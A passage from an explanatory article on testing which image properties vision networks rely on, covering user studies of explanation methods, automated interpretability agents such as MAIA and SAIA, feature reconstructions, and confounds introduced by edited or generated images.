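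In the training images, the animal's colour helped predict the label when the legs were ambiguous. The shape of the blocks was also correlated with the label, but only when the legs were already enough to predict it. Background colour and posture were unrelated to the label. The researchers then changed one property at a time and recorded the network's response.

| Property changed | How often the label changed | R² |
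|---|---|---|
| Position of the legs | 41.7% | 0.93 |
| Colour of the animal | 7.1% | 0.75 |
| Shape of the blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 |
| Bending of the body | 3.6% | 0.00 |
| Colour of the background | 2.6% | 0.01 |

R² is the share of the variation in the network's output changes that a straight-line fit to the changes in the property explains. Changing the blocks' shape altered the label barely more often than bending the body, an irrelevant change. But rounder blocks tended to push the output in one direction, while bending pushed it either way at random. In the corner test, too, the researcher should check that the corners shift the output in the same direction for most photographs, since a network can be sensitive to almost any edit.

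### Can people find the cause with better explanations?

Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people with academic degrees and assigned each to one of three kinds of explanation. Participants judged whether each of five properties was relevant to the network. The analysis covers 192 people, after the researchers excluded those whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding.

As a baseline, one group saw 50 images in five columns, sorted by the network's output from "very certain" of one animal, through "unsure", to "very certain" of the other.

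A second group saw counterfactuals, which are altered versions of an image that produce a different output. The network was invertible, so the researchers could turn its internal features back into an image. If z is the list of features for an image and w the list of weights that the network uses to compute its output, they made the counterfactual from

z′ = z + αw

where α sets the size and direction of the change. Each row of the display showed one animal gradually changing as α increased.

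The third group saw concepts, which were directions in the network's internal space that a program had found automatically. Each concept came with example images that had the relevant regions highlighted.

| Property | Sorted images | Counterfactuals | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs (relevant) | 85.9% | 100.0% | 45.8% |
| Animal colour (relevant) | 59.2% | 82.3% | 32.2% |
| Block shape (relevant) | 93.0% | 90.3% | 32.2% |
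| Background (irrelevant) | 95.8% | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| Posture (irrelevant) | 70.4% | 71.0% | 32.2% |
| All five | 80.8% | 84.5% | 32.2% |

Counterfactuals were not significantly better than the sorted images overall. They helped people find the colour cue, but made them more likely to think the background mattered. The counterfactuals had changed the background slightly, and of the 21 people who reported noticing this, 12 concluded that the background was relevant.

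People who saw concepts did worse than guessing. Someone who called every property irrelevant would have scored 40 per cent. The explanations seem to have misled people, since 81 per cent wrongly thought the background mattered and 54 per cent wrongly thought the legs didn't. One participant expected a relevant feature to be highlighted by itself, but every image had at least the whole animal highlighted. The result may reflect this set of concepts more than concepts in general, because the five shown were only weakly correlated with the network's output.

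The sorted images probably worked well because the properties often appeared without one another. People could see red and blue animals of both kinds, against many different backgrounds. Ordinary photographs of eyes and faces would help much less, because the two usually appear together. Even with the sorted images, many people assumed that a relevant property had to apply to every image, and most of those who did missed the colour cue.

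Achtibat and colleagues compared plain saliency maps with a method that shows both where a feature is and what it looks like. Their method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), extends LRP, which passes credit back through the network:

credit passed from j to i = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the credit unit j has received, zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributes to unit j, and zⱼ is the total of these contributions. If unit j has a credit of 6 and gets 3 of its total of 4 from unit i, it passes 4.5 to unit i. CRP uses the same rule but passes credit only through the chosen channels in a layer, so the map shows only their share of the credit. Each map appears beside photographs in which the same channel contributed most to the output. These may differ from the photographs that activate the channel most.

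For the user study, the researchers trained two VGG-16 networks, one that used a thick black border around the image and one that did not depend on it. Participants saw explanations for images with borders and answered whether the border had affected the prediction. Each of the five methods had 25 participants. The table shows the two best methods and the worst.

| Method | Correct when the network used the border | Correct when it did not |
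|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

CRP was significantly more accurate than the other methods, but false alarms, which most of the studies described earlier didn't measure, were still common. At these rates, if 20 of 100 networks used a border, 45 per cent of the reports from people using CRP would be correct, compared with 28 per cent for Grad-CAM. Participants knew about the border in advance, so the study doesn't show whether CRP would help anyone discover a cue they hadn't thought of.

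People rated CRP the least clear of the five methods. They were most confident with Integrated Gradients, which left them at chance.

### Systems that design their own experiments

Running such checks by hand takes a long time, so researchers have begun to automate them. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses a model that processes images and text to plan experiments on another network. The project's web page, from MIT CSAIL, criticises earlier automated labels as one-shot hypotheses that don't give a causal explanation. MAIA can test a hypothesis, revise it and test again.

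For example, MAIA might find that the photographs that strongly activate a unit all show dogs on lawns. It could generate one image of a dog on a beach and another of an empty lawn, measure the unit's activation on both, and then replace the grass in the original photographs.

MAIA's descriptions were comparable to those of human experts, both on several trained networks and on synthetic units for which the researchers knew the correct description. The synthetic units are the stronger test, because experts can be wrong about real ones. MAIA also helped reduce networks' sensitivity to spurious features and identify images the networks were likely to misclassify. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses this approach, giving a MAIA agent 25 rounds to describe a feature and telling it to prefer small experiments of one to three prompts or edits at a time.

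MAIA can stop at its first conclusion without checking it on new images. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds this check in a successor called SAIA. Once SAIA reaches a conclusion, a second language model writes prompts for two sets of images. Both sets show the object, but only one has the property that supposedly matters. If the network's average scores for the two sets are too close, SAIA looks for what it missed and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

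In one case, SAIA first concluded that a network gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. In the new images, scores were highest when a child was playing with the bear, which happens in many classrooms and elsewhere. This kind of misattribution would be hard to spot in a grid of photographs.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with a built-in dependence. Each model combined an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score if, for example, a bird was not on a beach. SAIA's conclusions improved with further rounds of checking and were significantly better than those of versions without checking. But a model that follows one clear rule is probably easier to explain than an ordinary network. SAIA was also applied to CLIP and the object detector YOLOv8, where there was no built-in answer to check its conclusions against. It reported that CLIP recognises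 teachers partly by classrooms and that YOLOv8 relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

### Turning an internal change into an image

Changing an internal feature shows what it does to the output, but not what the feature looks like. Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, address this by turning the changed activations back into an image. They use sparse autoencoder features from two recent vision transformers, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2. For a chosen feature, they change the activations h at the patches where it is most active:

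h′ = h + (γ − 1)zw

Here z is the feature's activation and w is its direction in the network's internal space. Setting γ = 0 removes the feature, and setting γ = 2 doubles its activation. A decoder trained to rebuild images from these activations then turns the result into an image.

The photographs that strongly activated one feature showed birds with pale tails. The feature could have represented the tail's colour, the tail's position or the bird being in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail became whiter, which suggested that the feature represented colour.

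To test whether such images help, a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, was asked which of two photographs would activate a feature more. The photographs in each pair were similar overall but differed greatly in how strongly they activated the feature. The table gives the language model's accuracy for DINOv3 features on NABirds, a collection of bird photographs, and on ImageNet.

| Evidence provided | Birds | ImageNet |
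|---|---|---|
| Strongly activating photographs | 66.3% | 74.7% |
| The same, with reconstructions | 68.2% | 71.4% |
| The same, with weakly activating photographs | 73.0% | 76.9% |
| All three | 74.8% | 76.2% |

Adding reconstructions to both kinds of photograph improved accuracy by up to 1.8 points in seven of the eight combinations of network and dataset, all except DINOv3 on ImageNet. Weakly activating photographs helped more on the bird images and are much easier to obtain, so it makes sense to add them first.

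These results are limited evidence about people because a language model made the choices. Gu and colleagues also excluded features with more than 20 per cent of their activation on the background, so the benchmark leaves out the features most likely to reveal a background shortcut.

The reconstructions weren't always faithful either. When the researchers passed the new images back through the network, the chosen feature had changed in the intended direction only 64.4 per cent of the time. The figure was 87.0 per cent for whole-image features, which they altered indirectly through combinations of patch features.

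### Unnatural edits and correlated generators

A common objection to all these tests is that they show how a network responds to strange images. A photograph with a grey square over an eye is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may drop because of the square and not the missing eye. Pure black triangles pasted over the corners of a skin photograph could affect the score for the same reason.

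Researchers can estimate how much of the change in score comes from editing itself by making an edit of the same kind and size to an irrelevant part of the image. They can also vary the method, for example by blurring a region in one copy and filling it with nearby texture in another. If the score drops by about the same amount each time, the missing content is a more likely cause than the editing method. Sharma chose blurring because it creates fewer sharp edges than a block of plain colour, though he acknowledges it may still produce unfamiliar images.

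Realistic generated images avoid grey squares but bring back co-occurrence. Suppose a network gives teddy bears a score of 0.9 when a child is present and 0.4 otherwise, whatever the setting. An image generator includes a child in 80 per cent of its classroom pictures and 30 per cent of the others. The average scores are

classroom: 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80

elsewhere: 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55

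Classrooms have no effect on the score, although they seem to raise it by 0.25. Generating more pictures wouldn't help, because the generator would keep adding children to the classrooms. But if the researcher sorts the pictures by whether they show a child, the difference disappears, because the score is 0.9 with a child and 0.4 without one in both settings.

This only works if the researcher thinks of children. A more general precaution is to measure what else an edit changed. Sixt and colleagues trained a second network, on images without the built-in correlations, to estimate every property of their animals. By its estimates, the counterfactuals changed the legs by 0.66 and the background by 0.045, which confirmed what some participants had noticed. Gu and colleagues pass the reconstruction back through the original network, which can likewise identify images that failed to change the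 intended feature. For ordinary photographs, a researcher can limit side effects by taking only the edited region from the generator's output and every other pixel from the original.

Tests with natural photographs and tests with edited ones tend to fail for different reasons, so a result that holds in both is more convincing. To test the effect of dark corners, someone could photograph the same lesion twice, setting the instrument to darken the corners in only one picture. The lighting or magnification might change slightly, but neither picture would need editing.
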